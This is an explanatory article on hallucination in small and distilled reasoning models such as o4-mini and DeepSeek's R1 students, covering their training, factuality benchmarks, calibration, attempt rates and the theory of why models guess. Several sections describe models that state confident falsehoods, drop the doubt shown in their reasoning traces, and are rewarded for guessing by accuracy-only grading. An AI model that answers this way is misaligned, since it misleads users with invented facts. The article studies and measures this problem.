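# Hallucination in small and distilled reasoning models

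## What is a small reasoning model, and what counts as a hallucination?

A small reasoning model is a cheap language model that writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. Examples include OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, and the models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training smaller models on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. These models are strong at mathematics and programming for their price. However, testers, including OpenAI, have reported that several of them make false statements more often than larger models do when answering factual questions about people and obscure subjects. Such false statements are usually called hallucinations.

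There is no fixed cutoff for a "small" model. Engineers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. Its smaller versions range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion, and the largest of these is small only compared with R1. OpenAI does not publish o4-mini's parameter count but considers it one of its smaller models. OpenAI has since retired o4-mini, and the *GPT-5 System Card* lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as its successor.

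### Stored knowledge and closed-book questions

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, leaves many facts encoded in the model's parameters. The facts it can produce from those parameters, without a search engine or document, are its stored knowledge, which research papers often call "parametric knowledge". A closed-book question is a factual question that the model must answer from stored knowledge alone, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010.

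A closed-book test is fair only if the model has had a chance to learn the facts it covers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, therefore requires Wikipedia to support every answer in its closed-book part, since developers very probably train on Wikipedia. A wrong answer there suggests that the model either did not retain the fact or retained it but failed to produce it.

Training a model to reason is different from teaching it facts. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* distinguishes additional pretraining, which gives a model a more accurate picture of the world and reduces hallucinations, from reasoning training, which teaches it to think before it responds. This is a developer's summary, and the passage gives no experimental evidence for it, but it explains how a model can be very good at algebra and still know little about minor footballers.

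### What a reasoning model does when it answers

An ordinary language model begins its answer with the first word it generates. A reasoning model generates other text first, one word or word fragment (a "token") at a time, with each new token depending on everything before it. Generating this text is called thinking, and the text itself is called the reasoning trace. Many products hide the trace or show only a summary. DeepSeek found that its R1 model used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of competition mathematics problems, but fewer than 100 on a question like 1 + 1.

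Suppose a user asks for the birth year of Ilmar Veskoja, an Estonian bridge engineer. Both the man and the trace below are inventions, but the manner is typical:

> The question is about Ilmar Veskoja, a bridge engineer. I recall a Veskoja who worked near Tartu in the 1930s. Engineers of that period usually qualified at about 25, so a birth year around 1905 makes sense. Wait, there was also a Veskoja who taught in Tallinn, born in 1908. That is probably the same man, and 1908 fits the career. The answer is 1908.

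The model then replies that Ilmar Veskoja was born in 1908, without having looked anything up. The arithmetic about careers is reasonable, but it relies on two "memories" that may be false, and the reply leaves out the doubt in the trace. The model could instead have concluded in its trace that it had no reliable information, and replied that it did not know.

### Three ways to train one

Developers use different methods to produce this behaviour, and *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) groups models by method.

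The longest route begins with a cold start, which is a round of supervised fine-tuning (further training in which a model learns to reproduce example responses) on long reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes next. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained R1 this way and then added further rounds of both kinds of training. In *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and training weighted each attempt by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about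 −0.6.

Automatic checking limits what such training can cover. The supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. It added 66,000 general prompts, some of them factual questions, but only near the end of training, and separate models trained on preferences scored the answers to them.

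Reinforcement learning can also produce a reasoning model without any example traces. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, starting from a base model, which has only been pretrained. The model was given a template with reasoning first and an answer second, and was rewarded for correct answers and for keeping to the format. It developed long traces, and late in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them. The traces were also hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which is part of why DeepSeek gave R1 a cold start on example traces.

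Small reasoning models are commonly made by distillation, which costs less than the alternatives. A large "teacher" model writes reasoning traces and answers, and a smaller "student" learns to reproduce them by supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained six students on about 800,000 samples without reinforcement learning, although it expected that adding some would improve them considerably. Roughly 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only responses with correct answers. The rest covered other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions. DeepSeek built the two smallest students on versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 specialised for mathematics, rather than on general-purpose models. Differences in factual recall between these two and the larger students may therefore reflect their starting models as well as their sizes.

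| Model | Parameters | How it learned to reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (six models) | 1.5 to 70 billion | Supervised fine-tuning alone, on R1's output |
| Qwen3, smaller dense versions | 0.6 to 14 billion | Distillation in two phases |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | 9 billion | Cold start, then reinforcement learning |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, DeepMath-Zero | 7 billion | Reinforcement learning alone |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning alone |
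| OpenAI o4-mini | Undisclosed | Reinforcement learning; the rest undisclosed |

Alibaba's Qwen3 models fit the scheme badly. Yao and colleagues put Qwen3-14B among the models trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, but the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two phases of training. The student first imitated the teacher's text, then wrote its own responses and was trained to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. Both phases are distillation, but the second corrects the student's own writing, which imitation alone does not do. Results for Qwen3-14B are therefore weak evidence about the effects of imitation alone.

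Little is publicly known about how o4-mini was built. OpenAI (2025) states in the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* that it produced its o-series models through large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The card does not give o4-mini's size, and its account of training does not mention whether a larger model served as teacher. In its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, Stanford CRFM, a university group that scores developers on disclosure, gave the company scores of zero for disclosing the amount of training data and the computing power used in the final training run. So nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence which part of o4-mini's training caused its errors.

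### Right, wrong and abstained

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. Its example is a chatbot that gave three different titles for one researcher's doctoral dissertation, all wrong.

Hallucinations are easier to count on tests of short factual questions, because a response can have only three outcomes. The model answers correctly, answers incorrectly, or abstains by giving no specific answer. On these tests, a wrong answer counts as a hallucination, while "I don't know" or advice to look the matter up counts as an abstention.

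These tests can mark an answer wrong even when the model expresses doubt, which makes them stricter about hedges than the everyday sense of "hallucination". *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds, while admitting doubt, that van Dijk may have scored too counts as wrong because it contradicts the reference answer.

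It can also be unclear whether a response counts as an abstention. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, ran an automatic grader repeatedly on the same responses to find those it graded inconsistently. One was a response to a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The model replied that the programme never gives a number, only that he had been there a long time. The reference answer is seven. Whether that reply is an abstention or a false claim about the programme is a judgement call, so the error count of a model that often answers this way will depend on the grader's instructions.

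In tests that ask a model to summarise a document or answer questions about it, a hallucination is a claim that the document does not support, even if the claim is true. Suppose a model summarises an article about a company and correctly adds that the founder was born in Lyon. If the article never mentions Lyon, the model has hallucinated. If the article contains a mistake and the model repeats it, the repeated claim is false but does not count as a hallucination. Haas and colleagues separate these "grounding" tests from closed-book tests of stored knowledge, but news reports often quote a "hallucination rate" without explaining which kind of test it came from. A model can do well on one kind and badly on the other, and the evidence about small reasoning models and obscure facts comes mainly from closed-book tests.

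### The question sets

Four sets of questions supply much of that evidence.

SimpleQA is a public set of 4,326 short questions from OpenAI. Human trainers wrote each question to have a single answer that does not change over time, and a question stayed in only if another trainer independently reached the same answer. The writers also saw four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one response was wrong. No model in the original paper got half of the questions right. Because the questions were chosen to be hard, a model's error rate on SimpleQA is not an estimate of how often it errs in ordinary use. Some of the reference answers are also flawed, and Wei and colleagues estimate the set's error rate at around 3%.

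SimpleQA Verified is a selection of 1,000 of those questions, cleaned up by Haas and colleagues at Google. The original set was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The researchers removed near-duplicates and questions with conflicting sources, balanced the topics, and set acceptable ranges for numerical answers. They also dropped questions that several leading models all answered correctly, to keep the set difficult. They classify only 3.7% of the questions as requiring reasoning, such as working out the gap between two dates, and 7.3% as requiring more than one step. Nearly all the rest test recall, where extra thinking can help only by making the model more likely to retrieve the fact.

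PersonQA is an internal OpenAI benchmark of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. The system card for o3 and o4-mini describes it in one line and doesn't give the number of questions. Outsiders cannot rerun it, check its reference answers or try it on another developer's model. Some of the most widely quoted figures about o4-mini come from it. In those results, a "hallucination" is an incorrect answer, as defined in OpenAI's later card for *ChatGPT agent*. Neither o3 nor o4-mini could browse the web during the test.

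TriviaQA is older and much easier. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected its roughly 95,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites. A typical question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese campaign of the Second World War (*The Guns of Navarone*). They meant it as a reading test and supplied each question with documents likely to contain the answer. Yao and colleagues gave their models 17,944 of the questions without the documents, making it a closed-book test. TriviaQA is now too easy to distinguish between the best models, but small models still miss enough questions for it to be useful.

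### Calibration

A model that is sometimes wrong is less dangerous if its confidence matches its accuracy. This match is called calibration. A perfectly calibrated model is right on 75% of the questions it answers with 75% confidence. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. They asked models to state a confidence percentage with each answer, and they also asked a model the same question 100 times and used the frequency of its most common answer as its confidence.

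The standard summary figure is expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues. The tester sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. In the notation of *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), with *n_b* answers in bin *b* and *N* answers in all:

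ECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |accuracy in bin *b* − confidence in bin *b*|

In a hypothetical example, a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them (75%) right, a gap of 15 points. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 (55%) right, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11 points.

A model can have a perfect expected calibration error of zero and still get most answers wrong. For example, a model that answers one question in five correctly and attaches 20% confidence to every answer scores zero. Its confidence also cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, because it is always the same.

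## What have developers and testers reported?

Concern about small reasoning models goes back largely to figures that OpenAI published with o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. On PersonQA, the company's internal set of questions about people, o4-mini answered 48% wrongly, compared with 33% for the larger o3 and 16% for o1, an older large reasoning model.

o4-mini also gave the fewest right answers on PersonQA, at 36%, against 47% for o1 and 59% for o3. OpenAI reported a wider gap in accuracy on SimpleQA, where o4-mini got 20% of the questions right and 79% wrong. The figures for o1 were 47% right and 44% wrong, and for o3 they were 49% and 51%. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions, so chance in the choice of questions could move o4-mini's 79% by only a point or so either way. PersonQA's unpublished size rules out the same estimate there.

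The PersonQA figures attracted early attention. The blogger Willison (2025) copied the card's table five days after the release. His copy contains only PersonQA results, so OpenAI seems to have added the SimpleQA rows later. He doubted that the rise from o1 to o3 deserved the dozens of headlines it was getting.

### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI said it had expected o4-mini's result because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. The accuracy figures fit the claim about knowledge, but a model that lacks a fact can abstain instead of answering wrongly. If o4-mini had abstained on every PersonQA question it got wrong, its accuracy would still have been 36%, with no wrong answers.

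o3 is not a small model, and OpenAI explained its result differently. It said that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes both more accurate and more inaccurate ones. The PersonQA figures agree with this. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. On SimpleQA the differences were only 2 and 7. OpenAI did not say why o3 answers more readily, and it called for more research.

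In September 2026, Anthropic reported the same pattern in its own model Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstained less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 did. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

### Other small models from OpenAI

OpenAI released o3-mini, another small reasoning model, less than three months before o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported in the *OpenAI o3-mini System Card* that o3-mini answered only 14.8% of PersonQA questions wrongly, slightly below the figure for o1 and less than a third of the figure for o4-mini. It also answered fewer questions correctly than o4-mini (21.7% compared with 36%) and gave no specific answer to nearly two questions in three.

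A small model can therefore have a low wrong-answer rate, but one that abstains this often is not very useful for looking up facts about people. The comparison also fits poorly with OpenAI's explanation of o4-mini's errors, because o4-mini answered more questions correctly than o3-mini but also gave about three times as many wrong answers.

In the same card, o1-mini, an earlier small reasoning model, got 19.6% right and 27.4% wrong. GPT-4o-mini, a small model without reasoning training, got 28.4% right and 52.4% wrong. Accuracy across the three small models differs by about 9 points, and the wrong-answer rate by almost 38. The model without reasoning training has the highest wrong-answer rate. There is some doubt about which model it was, because OpenAI's table names GPT-4o-mini but the text introducing the table refers to GPT-4o, a larger model.

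In August 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They allow a cleaner comparison of sizes than o4-mini does, because OpenAI disclosed their parameter counts and describes the same training approach for both. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts them at 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion parameters. (Each model uses only a few billion of these for any one token.)

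The larger model is nearly six times the size of the smaller one but only slightly better at competition mathematics. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, at the highest reasoning setting and without tools, the larger model scored 92.5% and the smaller one 91.7%. The gap was much wider on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts. The larger model got 16.8% of the questions right and 78.2% wrong, while the smaller one got 6.7% right and 91.4% wrong.

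On PersonQA, the smaller model again answered about half as many questions correctly, but its wrong-answer rate was only 4 points higher because it abstained more often. Both models had lower accuracy and more wrong answers than o4-mini on both tests. OpenAI again attributed this to smaller models having less world knowledge, so it seems to be assuming that o4-mini is the largest of the three.

The table below collects the figures from the three cards, as percentages of all questions.

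| Model | Date of card | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | PersonQA right | PersonQA wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (no reasoning training) | January 2025 | – | – | 28.4 | 52.4 |
| o1-mini | January 2025 | – | – | 19.6 | 27.4 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | – | – | 21.7 | 14.8 |
| o1 | April 2025 | 47 | 44 | 47 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 49 | 51 | 59 | 33 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 20 | 79 | 36 | 48 |
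| o4-mini | August 2025 | 23.4 | 75.0 | 35.6 | 36.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 16.8 | 78.2 | 29.8 | 49.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 6.7 | 91.4 | 15.5 | 53.2 |

o4-mini appears twice because OpenAI published two different results for it. Between April and August its wrong-answer rate on PersonQA fell from 48% to 36.1%, while its accuracy hardly moved. About 12 questions in every 100 must have gone from wrong answers to abstentions. OpenAI does not explain the change. It may have tested a later version of the model, or used different instructions or a different grader.

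gpt-oss-120b looks about as error-prone as o4-mini if the April figure of 48% is used, but 13 points worse if the August figure of 36.1% is used. With either figure, o4-mini's rate is more than twice o3-mini's 14.8%. But the 48% that made o4-mini notorious is one measurement on a private test, and OpenAI's own later measurement was a quarter lower.

o4-mini's successor also shows that a small model need not answer so freely. According to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a compilation of published results, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% of SimpleQA wrong against o4-mini's 75%, at nearly the same accuracy.

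### DeepSeek-R1 and unsupported summaries

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, also tested DeepSeek's R1. It had models summarise short articles and checked each summary against its article. According to Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, R1 added unsupported content to 14.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.9% for V3, DeepSeek's model without reasoning training.

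This result is not evidence about small models or recall, although it is sometimes quoted alongside the o4-mini figures. R1 is a very large model with the same number of parameters as V3, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model. The task supplies all the facts the summary needs, and adding others counts against the model even if they are true.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. The 14.3% comes from HHEM, Vectara's model for detecting unsupported statements. Vectara also tried a Google method that uses general-purpose language models as judges. With three pairs of judges, R1's rate was between 3.1% and 4.4%, and V3's was between 2.0% and 3.0%. R1 still did worse with every pair, by a factor of about 1.5.

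The ranking of OpenAI's models depended on the judge. HHEM found unsupported content in 2.4% of o1's summaries and 1.5% of those by GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, but the general-purpose judges all gave o1 the lower rate. Vectara concluded that it was too early to say whether reasoning models hallucinate more.

Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* examines what R1 added to its summaries. One article said only that the programme *Weekly Idol* is hosted by the comedian Jeong Hyeong-don and the rapper Defconn. R1's summary called it a South Korean television show, which is correct but not stated in the article. Another article described police finding plants in "an elaborate grow house", and R1 wrote that they were cannabis. Vectara calls additions like these "benign", meaning that world knowledge or common sense supports them and a reader would probably accept them.

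Five people checked 50 pairs of summaries, each with one by R1 and one by V3. They found unsupported content in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's, and classed 33 of R1's cases and 7 of V3's as benign. That leaves 13 cases for R1 and 12 for V3, so benign additions account for almost all of the difference between the models in this sample. Vectara had picked pairs in which HHEM flagged only one of the two summaries, and it warns that this may have inflated R1's share of benign cases. Still, the check suggests that R1's high rate comes more from adding background knowledge than from getting things wrong.

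It also helps to explain why the judges disagreed. On the same sample, a general-purpose judge with a simple prompt matched the human verdict on only 14% of R1's summaries, while HHEM matched it on 88%. Vectara, which has a commercial interest in HHEM, presents this as a reason to use it. But the sample was selected using HHEM's own verdicts, so it is a poor basis for comparing HHEM with its rivals. Whether HHEM is the better judge also depends on whether the user minds true details that aren't in the source, as a lawyer summarising a contract might and someone skimming the news probably would not.

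On Vectara's leaderboard, reasoning models often had higher hallucination rates than their ordinary counterparts, which gave the company reason to suspect that reasoning itself contributed to the problem. The reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 1.8%, slightly above the ordinary version's 1.3%. The gap was much larger for Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which had a rate of 16.1%, compared with 3.0% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size.

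To test whether R1's reasoning traces were the source of its unsupported content, Vectara added the traces for each article to V3's prompt and told V3 to use them in writing the summary. If the traces were the source, V3's hallucination rate should have risen, but it fell slightly, from 3.9% to 3.3%. When Vectara only told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%.

Vectara concluded from this that reasoning is probably not the main cause. The experiment supports that conclusion for the reasoning text, but it doesn't rule out the training that taught R1 to reason. That training, which V3 never went through, could have changed how R1 writes its final answer, regardless of what the reasoning text contains. Vectara also suspects R1's training, but offers this only as a guess.

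None of these tests covers the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, so the 14.3% should not be applied to them. Evidence on those models comes from studies, such as the one by Yao and colleagues, that compare distilled models with the models they started from.

### Results since late 2025

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, provides more recent results. It requires models to recall facts about business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. These subjects are more professional than those in Haas and colleagues' SimpleQA Verified, where the largest topics are politics, science and technology, art and sport.

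Artificial Analysis uses the term "hallucination rate" differently from OpenAI. OpenAI divides the wrong answers by all the questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides them by only the questions that the model failed to get right:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The company also publishes a net score, in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate and a net score of zero.

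The two definitions can give very different rates for the same answers. Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's largest models, got 68% of the questions right and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. OpenAI would report that 22% as the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis would divide it by the 32% of questions the model did not get right, which gives a rate of about 69%. Comparing that 69% with o4-mini's 48% on PersonQA would be badly misleading even if the questions were the same, because the 48% uses OpenAI's definition.

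When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model at the time, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28% (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The larger Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus had the next lowest rates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the three most accurate models, but their hallucination rates were more than three times as high as Haiku's.

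Knowing less may lower a small model's hallucination rate, because the rate divides its wrong answers by the number of questions it failed to get right. But this can't fully explain why Haiku had a lower rate than OpenAI's large GPT-5.5, because Haiku also gave fewer wrong answers as a share of all questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Its wrong answers were therefore 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37% of all questions. Haiku's were at most 28% of all questions, however few it got right.

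Some much smaller models had even lower rates. On a later version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, as having the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, when run without reasoning. A model that small is unlikely to know many of the answers, and the 1% rate means it almost never guessed when it didn't know. It is not a reasoning model, so its result doesn't show how reasoning training affects models of that size, but it does show that a tiny model can learn to abstain.

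In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable. It also found that average net scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between its public and private questions, so there is little sign that developers have trained their models on the public ones.

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, two of Anthropic's larger models, had the three highest accuracy scores on the revised test. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it answered roughly 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% incorrectly. Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini but also gave more than four times as many wrong answers, so higher accuracy does not guarantee fewer errors, even among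 the strongest models.

The leading companies' current small models are harder to compare, partly because the companies describe them by speed and price rather than parameter count. *Claude Haiku 5.5* describes the model as Anthropic's cheapest and fastest small model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists three models: the flagship Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and most cost-efficient. Neither Haiku 5.5 nor Luna ranks in the top three for accuracy, net score or hallucination rate on the revised test. Those rankings do not show how far either model trails its company's larger models, or whether it gives more wrong answers than they do.

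The knowledge gap between small and large models seems to persist, with larger models leading on accuracy in the 2026 results as they did on SimpleQA and PersonQA in 2025. The difference in wrong answers is much less consistent. o4-mini gave far more wrong answers than o1, but o3-mini gave slightly fewer than o1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku gave fewer than GPT-5.5. A small reasoning model can be expected to give fewer right answers on obscure facts, but its size is a poor guide to how often it will make up an answer.

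## How do attempt rates and the number of claims change the comparison?

The number of false answers a model gives depends on how often it answers and on how often its answers are wrong. A single "hallucination rate" mixes the two, and testers mix them in at least three ways. Each method starts from the same counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, but divides the wrong answers by something different:

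- wrong-answer rate = wrong / (right + wrong + abstained)
- error rate among attempts = wrong / (right + wrong)
- Artificial Analysis' rate = wrong / (wrong + abstained)

Wei and colleagues report "correct given attempted", which is 100% minus the error rate among attempts. SimpleQA has no grade for partly right answers, so Artificial Analysis' formula does not need its term for them here.

The attempt rate, (right + wrong) / (right + wrong + abstained), connects two of these measures:

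wrong-answer rate = attempt rate × error rate among attempts

A model can therefore lower its wrong-answer rate by answering less often, without learning anything.

### Two small models on SimpleQA

OpenAI illustrates this with the SimpleQA results of o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The table gives all three rates, as percentages, for these two models and three others that OpenAI tested for its GPT-5 system card.

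| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of attempts | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 | 99 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 | 33 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 58 | 74 | 35 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 46 | 100 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 42 | 89 |

o4-mini's wrong-answer rate is 2.9 times its successor's. It attempts about 2.1 times as many questions, and its error rate among attempts is about 1.4 times as high. Most of the gap therefore comes from willingness to answer. Some of the difference in error rates probably does too, because a model that skips the questions it is least sure of leaves itself the easier ones.

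The choice of rate can also reverse a ranking. The tiny gpt-5-thinking-nano has a lower wrong-answer rate than the large gpt-5-thinking (31% against 40%) and a far lower rate by Artificial Analysis' formula. But 74% of the answers it gives are wrong, against 42% for the large model. The error rate among attempts is more useful for judging an answer already in hand, and the wrong-answer rate for estimating how many mistakes someone will have to correct after a thousand queries.

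An experiment by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, strongly suggests that o4-mini and its successor differ mainly in how readily they answer, rather than in what they know. They ran SimpleQA on both models, calling the successor GPT-5-mini. With the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. They then added an instruction that abstaining would earn nothing, so the model should always make its best guess. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and o4-mini got 20.2% right and 79.3% wrong.

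o4-mini's very high error rate is close to that of its successor, GPT-5-mini, when GPT-5-mini is told to guess. The experiment also suggests that GPT-5-mini tended to abstain on questions it would have gotten wrong. When told to guess, it gave about 6 more right answers and about 56 more wrong ones per 100 questions. Only about one in ten of these extra answers was right, compared with more than four in ten of the answers it gave when it could abstain.

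### What a wrong answer costs

Accuracy alone puts o4-mini ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, 24 to 22. Wei and colleagues suggest a score that also charges for errors, with one point for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and a deduction of *p* points for a wrong answer. Per 100 questions:

- o4-mini: 24 − 75*p*
- gpt-5-thinking-mini: 22 − 26*p*

The two scores are equal when 49*p* = 2, or *p* ≈ 0.04. With any larger deduction, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores higher. o4-mini is the better choice only for someone who would accept about 25 extra wrong answers to gain one right one. In Kalai and colleagues' results with the plain questions, the scores are equal at *p* ≈ 0.08, which is still tiny.

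Neither model does well when errors are heavily penalized. At *p* = 1, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4, both lower than the score for answering "I don't know" to every question.

The deduction also determines when a guess is worthwhile. With a deduction of *p*, a guess with probability *q* of being right earns *q* − *p*(1 − *q*) on average, which is positive only when *q* is greater than *p* / (1 + *p*). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the deduction is 1, above 90% when it is 9, and at any confidence above zero when there is no deduction.

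Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines accuracy with the share of attempts that are right:

F = 2 × right / (2 × right + 2 × wrong + abstained)

gpt-5-thinking-mini has a higher F-score than o4-mini, 30% to 24%. But the F-score can reward guessing. Wei and colleagues point out that a guess with at least an even chance of being right always raises the expected score. Their formula implies that even a less likely guess helps if its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score. For o4-mini, that threshold is 12%.

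### The case against accuracy-only grading

If most tests don't penalize errors, developers who choose models by their test scores will tend to choose models that guess. OpenAI published this argument in a September 2025 preprint by Kalai and three co-authors, and the 2026 paper in *Nature* develops it.

Kalai and colleagues prove that when a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Their example is a question about a birthday that the model can only guess. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, and "I don't know" has none. If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on accuracy even though the other model never states a falsehood.

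They then looked at ten influential evaluations and found that only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is small. WildBench's ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly invented answer.

Leaderboards that list only accuracy can discourage improvements, as an experiment with four large reasoning models shows. The researchers had each model answer every SimpleQA question twice and then check whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the researchers recorded an abstention. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions, but it also cut accuracy from 49% to 42%, so the safer system would look worse on such a leaderboard.

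They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric". The prompt might say that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. A model that can adjust its behaviour could then guess on an exam and abstain more readily elsewhere. GPT-5-mini's response to the instruction to guess shows that a small reasoning model can at least adjust toward guessing.

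### Facts that appear only once in training

Grading helps explain why models keep guessing. Kalai and colleagues also explain why models produce specific falsehoods in the first place. Their explanation concerns pretraining and applies even if the training text contains no errors.

They begin by turning the language model into a classifier. Mix true statements from the training distribution with an equal number of random errors, and label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold (1 divided by the number of possible errors). They prove that

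generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is small. The term δ measures a form of miscalibration, the difference between the probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their frequency in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model makes few spelling mistakes because it can learn to tell good spelling from bad. But nothing in the text distinguishes an unknown person's birthday from the other 364 dates, so the model can't classify the dates reliably and generates wrong ones.

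For arbitrary facts like these, the result implies that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. The reasoning builds on an estimator devised by Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those birthdays are mentioned only once. Then there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday mentioned will belong to someone whose birthday has not yet appeared. A calibrated model gives dates about as often as its training text does, so it will usually produce a date for that person, and the date will almost always be wrong.

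The full theorem subtracts several terms:

hallucination rate ≥ share seen once − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and *N* is the number of training examples. With δ = 0, a 20% share gives a guaranteed minimum of about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. The 20% rule is therefore an approximation for very large amounts of data. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier form of the result, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The *Nature* paper cites later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support it.

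The theorem's formula does not include the number of parameters, so the minimum is the same for a large and a small model trained on the same text. Kalai and colleagues also allow for a separate kind of error that comes from a poor model. For example, language models are notorious for inventing titles of books and articles, even though real titles usually appear many times in training text. Limited capacity could produce errors of this kind.

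The theorem covers pretrained models that are calibrated in the sense of δ, so it does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Later training can teach a model to decline questions, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, and this breaks that calibration.

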